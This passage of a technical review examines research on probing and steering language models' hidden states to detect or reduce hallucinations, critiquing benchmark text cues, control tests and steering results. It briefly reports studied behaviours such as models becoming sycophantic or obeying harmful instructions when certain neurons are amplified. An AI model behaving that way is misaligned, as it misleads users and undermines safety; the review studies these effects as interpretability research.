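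Neither the size of the selected set nor its membership is fundamental. When Vankadaru and colleagues fitted an L1 probe to a whole layer, it kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, far more than Gao and colleagues found in entire models. The count depends on the strength of the penalty, so it does not measure how many neurons the model uses.

### What happens when researchers change the neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models generated text. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons control "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

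The experiment does not establish that last step. None of the four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. One test counts following a false document as over-compliance, but if hallucination means output that the document doesn't support, following it would be correct. Gao and colleagues also report no random-neuron control for the scaling test, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the network. They acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

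When Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons, Gemma's factual accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the medical version's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirmation of causal control. But removing a cause of hallucination should raise accuracy. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% and 46.7%, which looks more like general disruption than a control for hallucination. The way they selected neurons may partly explain these results, because they also kept neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is correct. They did not check whether the models kept their other abilities.

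Vankadaru and colleagues ran the most direct test of control, intervening on the 20% of examples they had held out. They changed the neurons with the highest contributions, the direction of greatest variance, or the mean-difference direction, and compared the effects with those of changing random neurons and unrelated directions. On their measure of how far an intervention moves the output, the effect was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions did not reliably make correct answers more or less likely.

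They also compared targeted and control interventions in each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found no significant difference in any of them after correcting for multiple tests. Some of these tests had little power to detect one. On the easiest dataset, three of the four models made so few errors that a 20% split would contain fewer than 50 of them. Targeted steering also had no advantage on the datasets with many errors, which provide a fairer test. The confidence interval for the average effect also suggests that a large benefit from the neurons they selected is unlikely.

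Two explanations fit the null result. Later layers may use the signal but receive it from so many neurons that changing a few makes little difference. Or the neurons may reflect the likelihood of an error without influencing the answer. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened at one layer at a time, so their experiment cannot tell which explanation is right. Changing the shared signal across several layers at once would be a better test, because the unchanged neurons could no longer supply it.

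## Text cues, control tests and transfer to other datasets

The hidden state at the end of an answer reflects whether the answer is true, but also its wording and length, the topic of the question and the type of task. If any of these other features differ between the correct and the hallucinated examples, a probe can use the difference and score well on test examples from the same source.

### How cues get into the data

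For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions and correct answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA, and had ChatGPT write a plausible false answer to each question. They told it to use at most about five words more than the correct answer. Many of the correct answers are very short, such as "Conservative" or "U.S. Highway 60", so five extra words can turn a phrase into a sentence. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a false answer that uses thirteen words to place two skyscrapers in Albany, although the question only asks for a city. ChatGPT also selected the more plausible of two candidate false answers, which makes the factual error harder to spot but does little to reduce differences in style.

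Length can also be a cue when models write the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer and to vary more in length, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

Other cues come from the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes more errors on history questions. A probe can then score well by detecting the topic, but it will predict an error on a question about Lincoln even if the model answers correctly. Likewise, if the model usually gets two-way choices right, a probe can score well by detecting that question format.

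### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for text cues on a large scale. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on two of the datasets with eleven other models. They call four of the datasets "teacher-forced" because the benchmark's answers appear in the prompt, and the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, "live-generated" because the model responds freely.

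The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state. DRIFT, the paper's own method, is a logistic regression on the differences between four layers' hidden states, each averaged over the answer.

| Dataset | Text baseline | Last-token probe | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
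| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, a baseline with no access to hidden states did slightly better than DRIFT. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way benchmarks are built explains much of the field's reported progress. They regard HaluBench as a real success for probes because last-token probes averaged 0.879 there across the twelve models. They consider RAGTruth an unsolved problem.

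The fall to 0.62 is good evidence that DRIFT's score on supplied answers is a poor guide to how it would perform in use. Text cues may not account for the whole difference of 0.34, because the re-run also replaced ChatGPT's errors with the model's own, which are probably harder to detect, and the new answers needed new labels.

### Problems with the audit

The text baseline's 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. Hussain and Kantarcioglu define the score as

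score = cosine(word vector of the false answer, word vector of the reference answer),

where the word vectors give more weight to rare words. A real detector never sees the reference answer. With the reference in hand, the task becomes trivial, because an answer that matches it is correct.

The formula as printed doesn't depend on which answer is being judged, so both answers to a question would get the same score, and with complete pairs the AUC would be exactly 0.5. The code may instead compare each answer with the reference, but if the correct answer is the reference, it would have the highest possible similarity, and the AUC on TruthfulQA should be close to 1 rather than 0.69. The surface-feature detector in *Judging by the Cover*, which uses only the answer, is better evidence of a text cue in HaluEval.

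The last-token probe's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is also puzzling, because Aiersilan found AUCs of at least 0.997 for last-token probes on its question-answering set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval as putting a correct and a false answer in the same prompt. Aiersilan ran the model on one answer at a time, as did Li, Cheng and colleagues when they tested whether models could recognise the false answers. The two probe studies seem to have given their models different text, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluEval results do not apply directly to Aiersilan's.

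Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that the text baseline explains 81% of the variance in AUC on the teacher-forced datasets. The baseline has one score per dataset, so it can explain only differences between datasets. In their main results table, those differences account for about 5% of the variance in AUC across the 22 methods. Most methods scored near 0.5 on every teacher-forced dataset, whatever the baseline's score.

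Some of the paper's other figures conflict:

- The summary diagram puts the text baseline at about 0.50 on live-generated data, but the results table has 0.77 for HaluBench.
- The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table has one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The one at 0.78 measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers.
- DRIFT's AUC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

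The HaluBench conflict matters most because the paper's positive conclusion about probes is based largely on that dataset. If the 0.77 figure is correct, HaluBench contains text cues.

HaluBench's own paper confirms that the benchmark uses supplied answers. Ravi and colleagues assembled about 15,000 examples, 10,000 of them from HaluEval's question-answering set. Four other datasets supplied 1,000 each, half with the dataset's correct answer and half with a version that GPT-4o altered slightly to contradict the source document. The remaining 900 came from RAGTruth. None of the twelve models in the audit wrote any of these answers, so the average of 0.879 is not a live-generation result. About two thirds of HaluBench also comes from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu say should "carry no weight in our conclusions".

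Two odd results also suggest that the classes in HaluBench differ in some simple, general way, such as length. One method reduces each answer to a single number, the angle between its hidden states at two layers. Its AUC on HaluBench was 0.31, which is 0.69 if the ranking is reversed. A DRIFT probe trained on RAGTruth did slightly worse than chance on RAGTruth itself, with an AUC of 0.437, but its AUC on HaluBench was 0.307, or about 0.69 when reversed. A detector that has learned nothing useful is unlikely to separate the classes this well without such a difference.

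RAGTruth contains natural errors. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it from nearly 18,000 responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, and had people mark the hallucinated passages. None of these six models is among the audit's twelve, so these responses don't test the audit's models on their own answers either. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu had their models write new responses, the human labels would not apply to the new text, and we would expect AUCs near 0.5. Other researchers have scored well above chance on RAGTruth, so the audit's result is unlikely to be the best achievable.

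### Task type in RAGTruth

Differences in hallucination rates between tasks explain some of those higher scores. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that models hallucinate far more often on the third task, data-to-text. In the test set for Llama-2-7B, about 82% of data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with 35% of answers to questions and 34% of summaries.

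They tried a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. For a detector with only two possible outputs,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of hallucinated responses flagged − share of correct responses flagged).

With equal numbers of responses per task, data-to-text makes up 54.4% of the hallucinated responses and 12.1% of the correct ones. Predicting hallucination only from whether a response is data-to-text therefore gives an AUC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that measures how the model uses the supplied text and its stored knowledge, had an AUC of 0.7325, or 0.746 in a second version. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's detector, had an AUC of 0.704.

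The shortcut is easy to find in hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the last token's state after the final layer, and it recognised the data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON-formatted data, with an AUC of 1.0.

| Method | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

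Both methods scored higher on the combined data than on any single task, because telling the tasks apart raises the combined score. Within data-to-text, ReDeEP ranked responses worse than chance. The logistic probe stayed above chance within all three tasks, on responses that Llama-2-7B wrote, so it detected more than the type of task. Its single-task AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69 are a better guide to how well it detects hallucinations than its combined AUC of 0.795.

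*Grounding Probes* reports a much higher AUC on RAGTruth, 0.894, for a probe on a model that did not write the responses. Length alone had an AUC of 0.664. Among responses of similar length, the probe still reached 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

Another possible cue is which model wrote the response. In the counts that Niu and colleagues report, GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 66%. Based on those counts, a detector that used only the task and the model's identity would have an AUC of about 0.84 over the whole corpus. That baseline is much harder to beat than length. In *Grounding Probes*, leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02, which makes it less likely that the probe relies on having learned each model's style. Testing the probe within each combination of task and model would show how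 well it detects hallucinations without these cues.

### Which control rules out which cue

Many researchers, including Lee and colleagues, shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. This test can reveal some leaks between training and test data and mistakes in the scoring code, but it cannot reveal a text cue, because shuffling also breaks the link between the cue and the labels. For example, if every false answer were ten words longer than the correct one, the AUC of a probe that measured length would still fall to 0.5 under shuffled labels.

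*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses random labels differently, to test probes that predict grammatical categories. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can memorise the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, much of the accuracy on the real task could come from the probe's capacity to memorise.

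Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as neural-network probes and more selective, meaning there was a larger gap between their accuracy on the real task and on a control task with random labels. A similar control for hallucination probes would give every answer to a question the same random label. A high score on new answers to those questions would show that the probe can recognise individual questions.

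High selectivity rules out memorisation, but a probe can still rely on a cue that varies with the real labels. On RAGTruth, a probe that detects JSON does well on the real labels and poorly on random ones, so it is highly selective without detecting hallucination. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the hidden states encode the property being probed, which is too strong a claim for hallucination.

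A control for a particular cue needs labels that preserve that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control measures how well the probe can recognise position by giving all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other information. The AUC with the real labels was higher than in the second control for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

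The same method would work on RAGTruth if the labels were shuffled within each task. A probe trained and tested on those shuffled labels could still reach an AUC of about 0.71 by recognising data-to-text prompts. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic probe, which had an AUC of 0.795, would then have a selectivity of only about 0.08.

Lee and colleagues found that length alone had an AUC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.511 on FaithDial. Removing the effect of length by regression changed the probe's AUC by at most 0.003, so length explains very little of their result. But the check doesn't cover phrasing, names or how specific an answer is, so they go too far in treating it as evidence against superficial features in general.

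A better text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the words of the answers, with the same labels and split as the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies such baselines to the datasets of short true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark used in 2023 to find linear "truth directions". The text-only classifiers scored close to chance on most of them. Researchers can therefore build datasets with few word cues, and we can be more confident in probe results on those datasets. But a simple word-based classifier could miss a cue that a language model represents, such as how common a claim is in its training text.

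### Why agreement between architectures is weak evidence

Lee and colleagues give the close agreement between Llama, Mistral and Qwen as another reason to think the signal is genuine. The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one model's training, but it does little to rule out a text cue. All three models process the same answers with the same labels, and any capable language model will represent length, phrasing and topic. If the false answers in HaluEval had a recognisable style, we would expect near-perfect AUCs for all three models, which is what Aiersilan reports.

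A truth signal could also produce this agreement if all the models had learned the relevant facts. But models differ in which facts they have learned, so a truth signal should vary somewhat between them. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results, the last-token probe had an AUC of 0.895 on HaluBench for Gemma-3-4b and 0.911 for Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than fifteen times larger. On TruthfulQA, the AUCs were 0.634 and 0.751 for the same models, and 0.874 for Qwen2.5-72B. The variation on TruthfulQA fits a truth signal better than the near-equal AUCs on HaluBench do, although large models may also represent subtle wording better.

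A more useful test of whether a probe relies on wording or knowledge would compare two models on facts that only one has learned. A probe that relies on wording should separate the true answer from the false one equally well in both models, whereas a probe that relies on knowledge should do so only in the model that has learned the fact. Merely running more models on the same text will not resolve the question.

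The argument needs adjusting when hallucination means disagreement with a supplied document, because the text then contains all the information needed to judge the answer. A model that didn't write the answer can therefore legitimately detect the error. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses probes on such models and reports similar performance across the middle layers of four models. For this task, the concern is that a probe may rely on cues in the answer alone, because a detector that ignores the document cannot check whether the document supports the answer.

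### Directions that fail on other datasets

A probe that relies on a dataset's quirks should do badly on a dataset without them. Lee and colleagues computed the mean-difference direction separately on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial. The average absolute cosine between directions from different datasets was only about 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, though this is still more than the 0.013 expected from random directions.

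Lee and colleagues then split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, and the directions from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.849. They infer that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination with its own direction, and that artefacts are not the main reason for the difference between datasets. The comparison doesn't support this inference, because the two halves share a format and a way of writing false answers as well as a type of error. The cosine would be high within TruthfulQA and low between datasets whether the direction reflected the type of error or the style of the dataset.

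They also took the direction from TruthfulQA's supplied answers and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, 370 of them hallucinated. The AUC was 0.477, about one standard error below 0.5. The directions from supplied and self-written answers had a cosine of −0.095. This failure is harder to dismiss because the benchmark was the same, so a change of topic cannot explain it. The pilot used one model and one dataset and tested the mean difference rather than the full probe, but it gives a strong reason not to assume that a direction from supplied answers will detect a model's own errors.

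Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about adapting a probe with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. For Mistral-7B, the adapted probes had an average AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset. A probe adapted to TruthfulQA reached 0.694 or 0.716, while Aiersilan got about 0.90 for a chat version of Mistral-7B by training from scratch on about 280 TruthfulQA examples. Starting from another dataset's probe may have lowered the AUC.

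Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Logistic regression had AUCs between 0.507 and 0.542. These figures may be too low, because they almost equal the classifier's average recall over the two classes, as happens when the AUC is computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores. A threshold that doesn't suit the new dataset can then lower the AUC to 0.5 even if the probe still ranks answers well. But SAPLMA's AUC, which appears to use continuous scores, was only 0.552 in the same test, so a bad threshold probably doesn't fully explain the low AUCs.

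Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56. But at the layer used in that comparison, probes tested on their own task reached only 0.56 to 0.60, so even a drop to chance would have been small.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports failures to transfer. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only when the probes were aligned. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word, since a cosine of 0.4 would be about thirty times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The failed transfers are better evidence than the cosines, because probe weights also depend on the noise they cancel, which can differ between datasets even if the mean difference does not.

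*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that truth probes are also sensitive to paraphrases and typos. Paraphrasing a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so this sensitivity suggests that the probes partly depend on wording.

### Directions that do transfer

Some probes work well on data unlike their training set. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, including negated ones, and tested them on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. Accuracy was 0.96 for Llama-2-13B and 0.99 for Llama-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a wording-only classifier on the same city statements, and it scored 0.50 on the translations. In some other transfers, the wording-only classifier fell well below chance because the cues it had learned predicted the opposite label in the new dataset. The probes' success on translations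 is therefore hard to attribute to shared vocabulary. However, researchers supplied these short, clean statements, so the result does not show that the same direction would detect a model's own errors.

*A Single Direction of Truth* tested transfer between two sets of news articles and defined hallucination as content the article does not support. A linear probe lost very little accuracy on the new set, while a semantic-similarity baseline fell to near chance. This suggests that the probe uses more than the general similarity in meaning between the article and the text. The test is fairly mild because both datasets consist of news.

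*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers a wider range of datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a dataset of "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on them, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. A direction that works across datasets can therefore exist even when training on one dataset does not find it.

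A simple model shows how. Suppose the mean difference in dataset i is

d(i) = t + c(i),

where t is a part common to all datasets and c(i) is a part specific to dataset i. If the specific parts all have the same length and are at right angles to t and to one another, a cosine of 0.12 between datasets means that each specific part is about 2.7 times as long as t. The direction from one dataset then has a cosine of only 0.35 with t. Averaging the directions from 40 datasets makes the specific parts largely cancel, and the cosine with t rises to 0.92. The near-orthogonal directions that Lee and colleagues found are thus compatible with a substantial common direction.

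In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 training datasets to look for a single boundary between a model's correct and incorrect outputs. They tested it on tasks and domains both inside and outside the training data, and concluded, with appropriate caution, that such a boundary "may indeed exist". Success on unfamiliar tasks is much better evidence for such a boundary than a high AUC on one benchmark, because a cue peculiar to one dataset would not help on the others.

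Training on varied datasets does not remove cues that many of them share. If false answers tend to be longer across most benchmarks, or a language model wrote most of them, the common part t will include that difference, and a probe could transfer widely by using it. Researchers can check for this by training a wording-only classifier, like those in *How High Is 0.6?*, on the same 40 datasets and measuring how widely it transfers.

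The common direction may also depend on the model's training. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models than in chat models, and the directions were more similar. Chat training seems to have moved sycophancy away from the other kinds of falsehood, so a probe that transfers well in a base model may need retesting on the chat version.

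## Steering: adding the direction during generation

A direction that separates true from false answers on many datasets may have no effect on the answers the model generates. Steering tests whether it does by adding the direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Several groups have tried this with truth or hallucination directions, with results ranging from near-complete control of the model's verdicts to no corrected answers.

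### Vector, place and dose

The operation itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv.

The researcher chooses the vector v, usually the mean-difference direction or the probe's weights, and the layer and token positions at which to add it. For example, they may add it only at the last token of the prompt, or at every token the model writes. Adding v at even one position can affect later tokens, because they attend to the changed position. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is towards hallucination or away from it.

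The researcher then runs the same prompts with and without the added direction and compares the answers. They repeat the run with random vectors of equal length added at the same place, and check how much adding the direction disturbs the model on unrelated text.

Some researchers give α as a length and others as a number of standard deviations along v, so an "equal dose" can mean either. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the states have a standard deviation of 1 along the mean difference but only 0.47 along the probe direction, because the probe's weights avoid noise. The same number of standard deviations is therefore a much smaller push along the probe direction. For example, 15 standard deviations is 7 units there and 15 along the mean difference.

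### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe on its output at the last token of 5,918 true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate on validation data. They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each one's output in the "truthful" direction at every token the model generated. Because the push is constant, it can be built into the model's bias terms and adds almost no computation.

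One fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged whether each answer was true, and another judged whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the two rates, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment", which counts as true. Li and colleagues searched for the best steering strength for each direction separately.

| Direction added | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Disturbance (KL) |
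|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The last column measures how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. Adding the mean difference changed them more than ten times as much as adding the random direction did. The random control is still useful because the search over doses presumably included larger doses of the random direction, none of which scored better.

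The gains were larger in models trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's main score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna became more truthful partly by giving less informative answers. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the main score by the share of true answers, fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering also made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" to more questions.

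It is less clear that steering changed what LLaMA-7B treats as true. In a version that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, the main score rose by 13 points, but multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The model generated better answers but ranked the supplied ones almost as before, so some of the gain may have come from more cautious wording. Putting a few example answers in the prompt scored higher than steering (49.5% against 43.5%), and doing both scored 51.4%.

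Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to other benchmarks without retuning. On TriviaQA, they tested whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, and accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. Accuracy rose 4.7 points on Natural Questions, scored in the same way, and about 4.5 points on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. These gains are modest, but a direction that reflected only the phrasing of TruthfulQA's answers would have been unlikely to produce them.

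### Mean difference against probe weights

Marks and Tegmark (2023) also found, in *The Geometry of Truth*, that the mean difference steered better than the probe weights. They gave LLaMA-2 models a few short statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for the model to label. To find where to intervene, they swapped hidden states between a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and one on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Swapping the states over the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect on the label. They took this as a sign that the model stores a judgement of the whole statement there.

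They then added or subtracted a direction at those positions and measured how much the model's verdict changed. A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. The test statements were all about the meanings of Spanish words, but the directions in this table came from other text.

| Direction computed from | Type | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
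|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities | Probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| True and false statements about cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe weights | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean-difference direction had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four sets of true and false statements. The gap was wide in the 13-billion-parameter model and small in the 70-billion-parameter one. But the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not show which direction would steer better.

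Some of the gap comes from the dose. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by its own probe's reading, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference d, that step is d itself. For probe weights w, its length is

|d| × cos(angle between w and d),

which is always shorter unless the two directions coincide. Its component along d is shorter again, by another factor of the cosine. If only that component mattered, a cosine between 0.41 and 0.46 would be enough to explain why the city probe's weights had 17% to 21% of the mean difference's effect in the smaller model. Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines in roughly that range. So the experiment does show that the probe weights are a poor guide to where to push, but a longer push along them might have worked considerably better.

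The direction in the last two rows of the table poses a more serious problem. It came from nonfactual text ending in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one, so it has nothing to do with truth. A probe along it classified true and false statements poorly on several datasets, yet adding it moved the 13B model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54. The Spanish statements can't show whether truth or plausibility explains the shifts, because truth and the model's own probability for the text correlate at 0.95 on them. Directions from true and false statements mostly had larger effects, so plausibility may not fully explain the results, but it could explain a large part of them.

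Marks and Tegmark measured how the model judged statements written by someone else. A model might use this direction when judging a statement but not when answering a question.

Lee and colleagues compared the two directions in a pilot on Qwen2.5-7B. They added a vector at layer 18 and measured the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Changing the dose along the mean difference from −2 to +2 moved this score by 0.058, or about 47 of the benchmark's 817 questions. Ten random vectors gave scores between 0.321 and 0.342. The scores at −2 and +2 fell outside this range, one above it and one below.

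With steering along the probe weights, the score stayed between 0.325 and 0.330 and did not rise or fall steadily. The probe was a much better detector than the mean difference on the same model and benchmark, with an AUC of 0.943 compared with 0.815, but steering along its weights had almost no effect on the model's choices.

This is reasonable evidence that the mean difference has a specific effect, though a small one. There were only ten controls, and their scores spread over 0.021. The paper does not describe keeping the test questions out of the data used to compute the vector. The outcome also depends on supplied answers, and the same type of direction was useless for detecting false answers that the chat version of this model wrote itself.

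The paper is also inconsistent about the direction's sign. It defines the direction as the hallucinated mean minus the factual mean, so adding a positive multiple should push towards hallucination. However, the appendix describes positive doses as pushing away from hallucination, and these doses raised the score. Most likely, the code used the opposite sign from the definition. If the code followed the printed formula, the vector had the opposite of the expected effect.

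### Good detectors that push the wrong way

A direction that detects a concept well can suppress that concept when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) searched for attention heads whose mean difference does this. It tested five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found examples for all 15 combinations of model and concept. In one case, a direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet adding more of it steadily lowered the model's wealth-seeking score.

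In the earlier linear model, g·d is negative for these directions, so the argument for pushing along the mean difference fails. Torop and colleagues picked the three strongest reversals for each combination, so their examples show that the problem exists in many places but not how common it is.

Inference-Time Intervention picks heads by how well they detect the concept and then pushes them all in the "positive" direction, so some of those pushes may work against the others. Torop and colleagues devised a test for this that needs no generated text. They push one head and check whether the readings of later heads that also detect the concept rise or fall. If the readings fall on average, they flip the sign of the push on the first head. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

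Most of those experiments concerned other concepts, and the correction did not always help with truthfulness. In Qwen, the original method raised the truthfulness score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the corrected one raised it only to 0.86. Torop and colleagues also cite later work in which the original method more than doubled the baseline score for some models and concepts but matched it or did worse for others. Reversed heads could explain some of this variation. Either way, a high AUC does not show whether adding a direction will raise or lower the score.

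### Fewer hallucinations, more repetition

The largest reported change in hallucination itself comes from *A Single Direction of Truth*, which steered a model while it summarised news articles. The steering vector was the weight vector of a logistic-regression probe, so how to interpret the result depends on how the probe was trained.

Each training example was an article followed by a summary in which GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten a sentence. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to add a made-up detail for the hallucinated version and to use only information taken directly from the article for the factual version. A separate "observer" model processed the article and summary together, and the probe used that model's hidden state at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.99 on one set of news summaries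 and 0.97 on another. The best baseline, which uses attention patterns, scored 5 to 8 points lower.

In ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories, the classes differ in whether the ending logically contradicts the story. In one contradictory story, for example, a bald man goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 was 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B as the observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67. The probe detects some contradictions, but it is much better at detecting new details in news summaries.

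Training the 9B observer on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings raised the F1 to 0.89. The paper interprets this as an improvement in detecting what the story supports. But if the stories are evenly split between correct and incorrect endings, those 1,000 would be all the correct endings in the dataset, including any in the test fold. The F1 may have risen only because the observer had already been trained on them.

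For the steering test, the researchers trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and scaled its weight vector to length 1. They added a multiple of this vector to the same layer once, at the start of generation. The model wrote 128 summaries for each multiple tested, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained anything the article did not support.

| Dose | Summaries with a hallucination | Repetition rate |
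|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| +60 | 0.86 | under 0.05 |

With 128 summaries per dose, the difference between 0.35 and 0.86 is far too large to be chance, so pushing along the probe's weights clearly changed what the model wrote. But at the end of the dose range with fewer hallucinations, most of the output was repetitive. A summary that keeps repeating one supported phrase makes few claims and therefore few false ones, so the judge would pass it even though it is a bad summary.

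In the same paper, the researchers ran a probe of this kind, trained on Gemma-2-9B, on a million passages of ordinary text. The lowest scores consistently went to passages with repeated phrases, but the researchers found no pattern among the highest. This fits the training data, in which factual sentences restated the article and hallucinated ones added something new. The direction may therefore run from repetition to novelty, and hallucination may increase along it because new material is more often unsupported.

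The paper reports no control with random vectors for this test. Adding a random vector of length 60 might also have made the text stray from the article, and the judge could answer only "hallucination" or "no hallucination", even if the text was incoherent. The direction is causal in the narrow sense that adding it raised the hallucination rate. The result doesn't yet show that the effect is specific to this direction, or that one could use the vector to get accurate summaries.

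### No corrections in 42 settings

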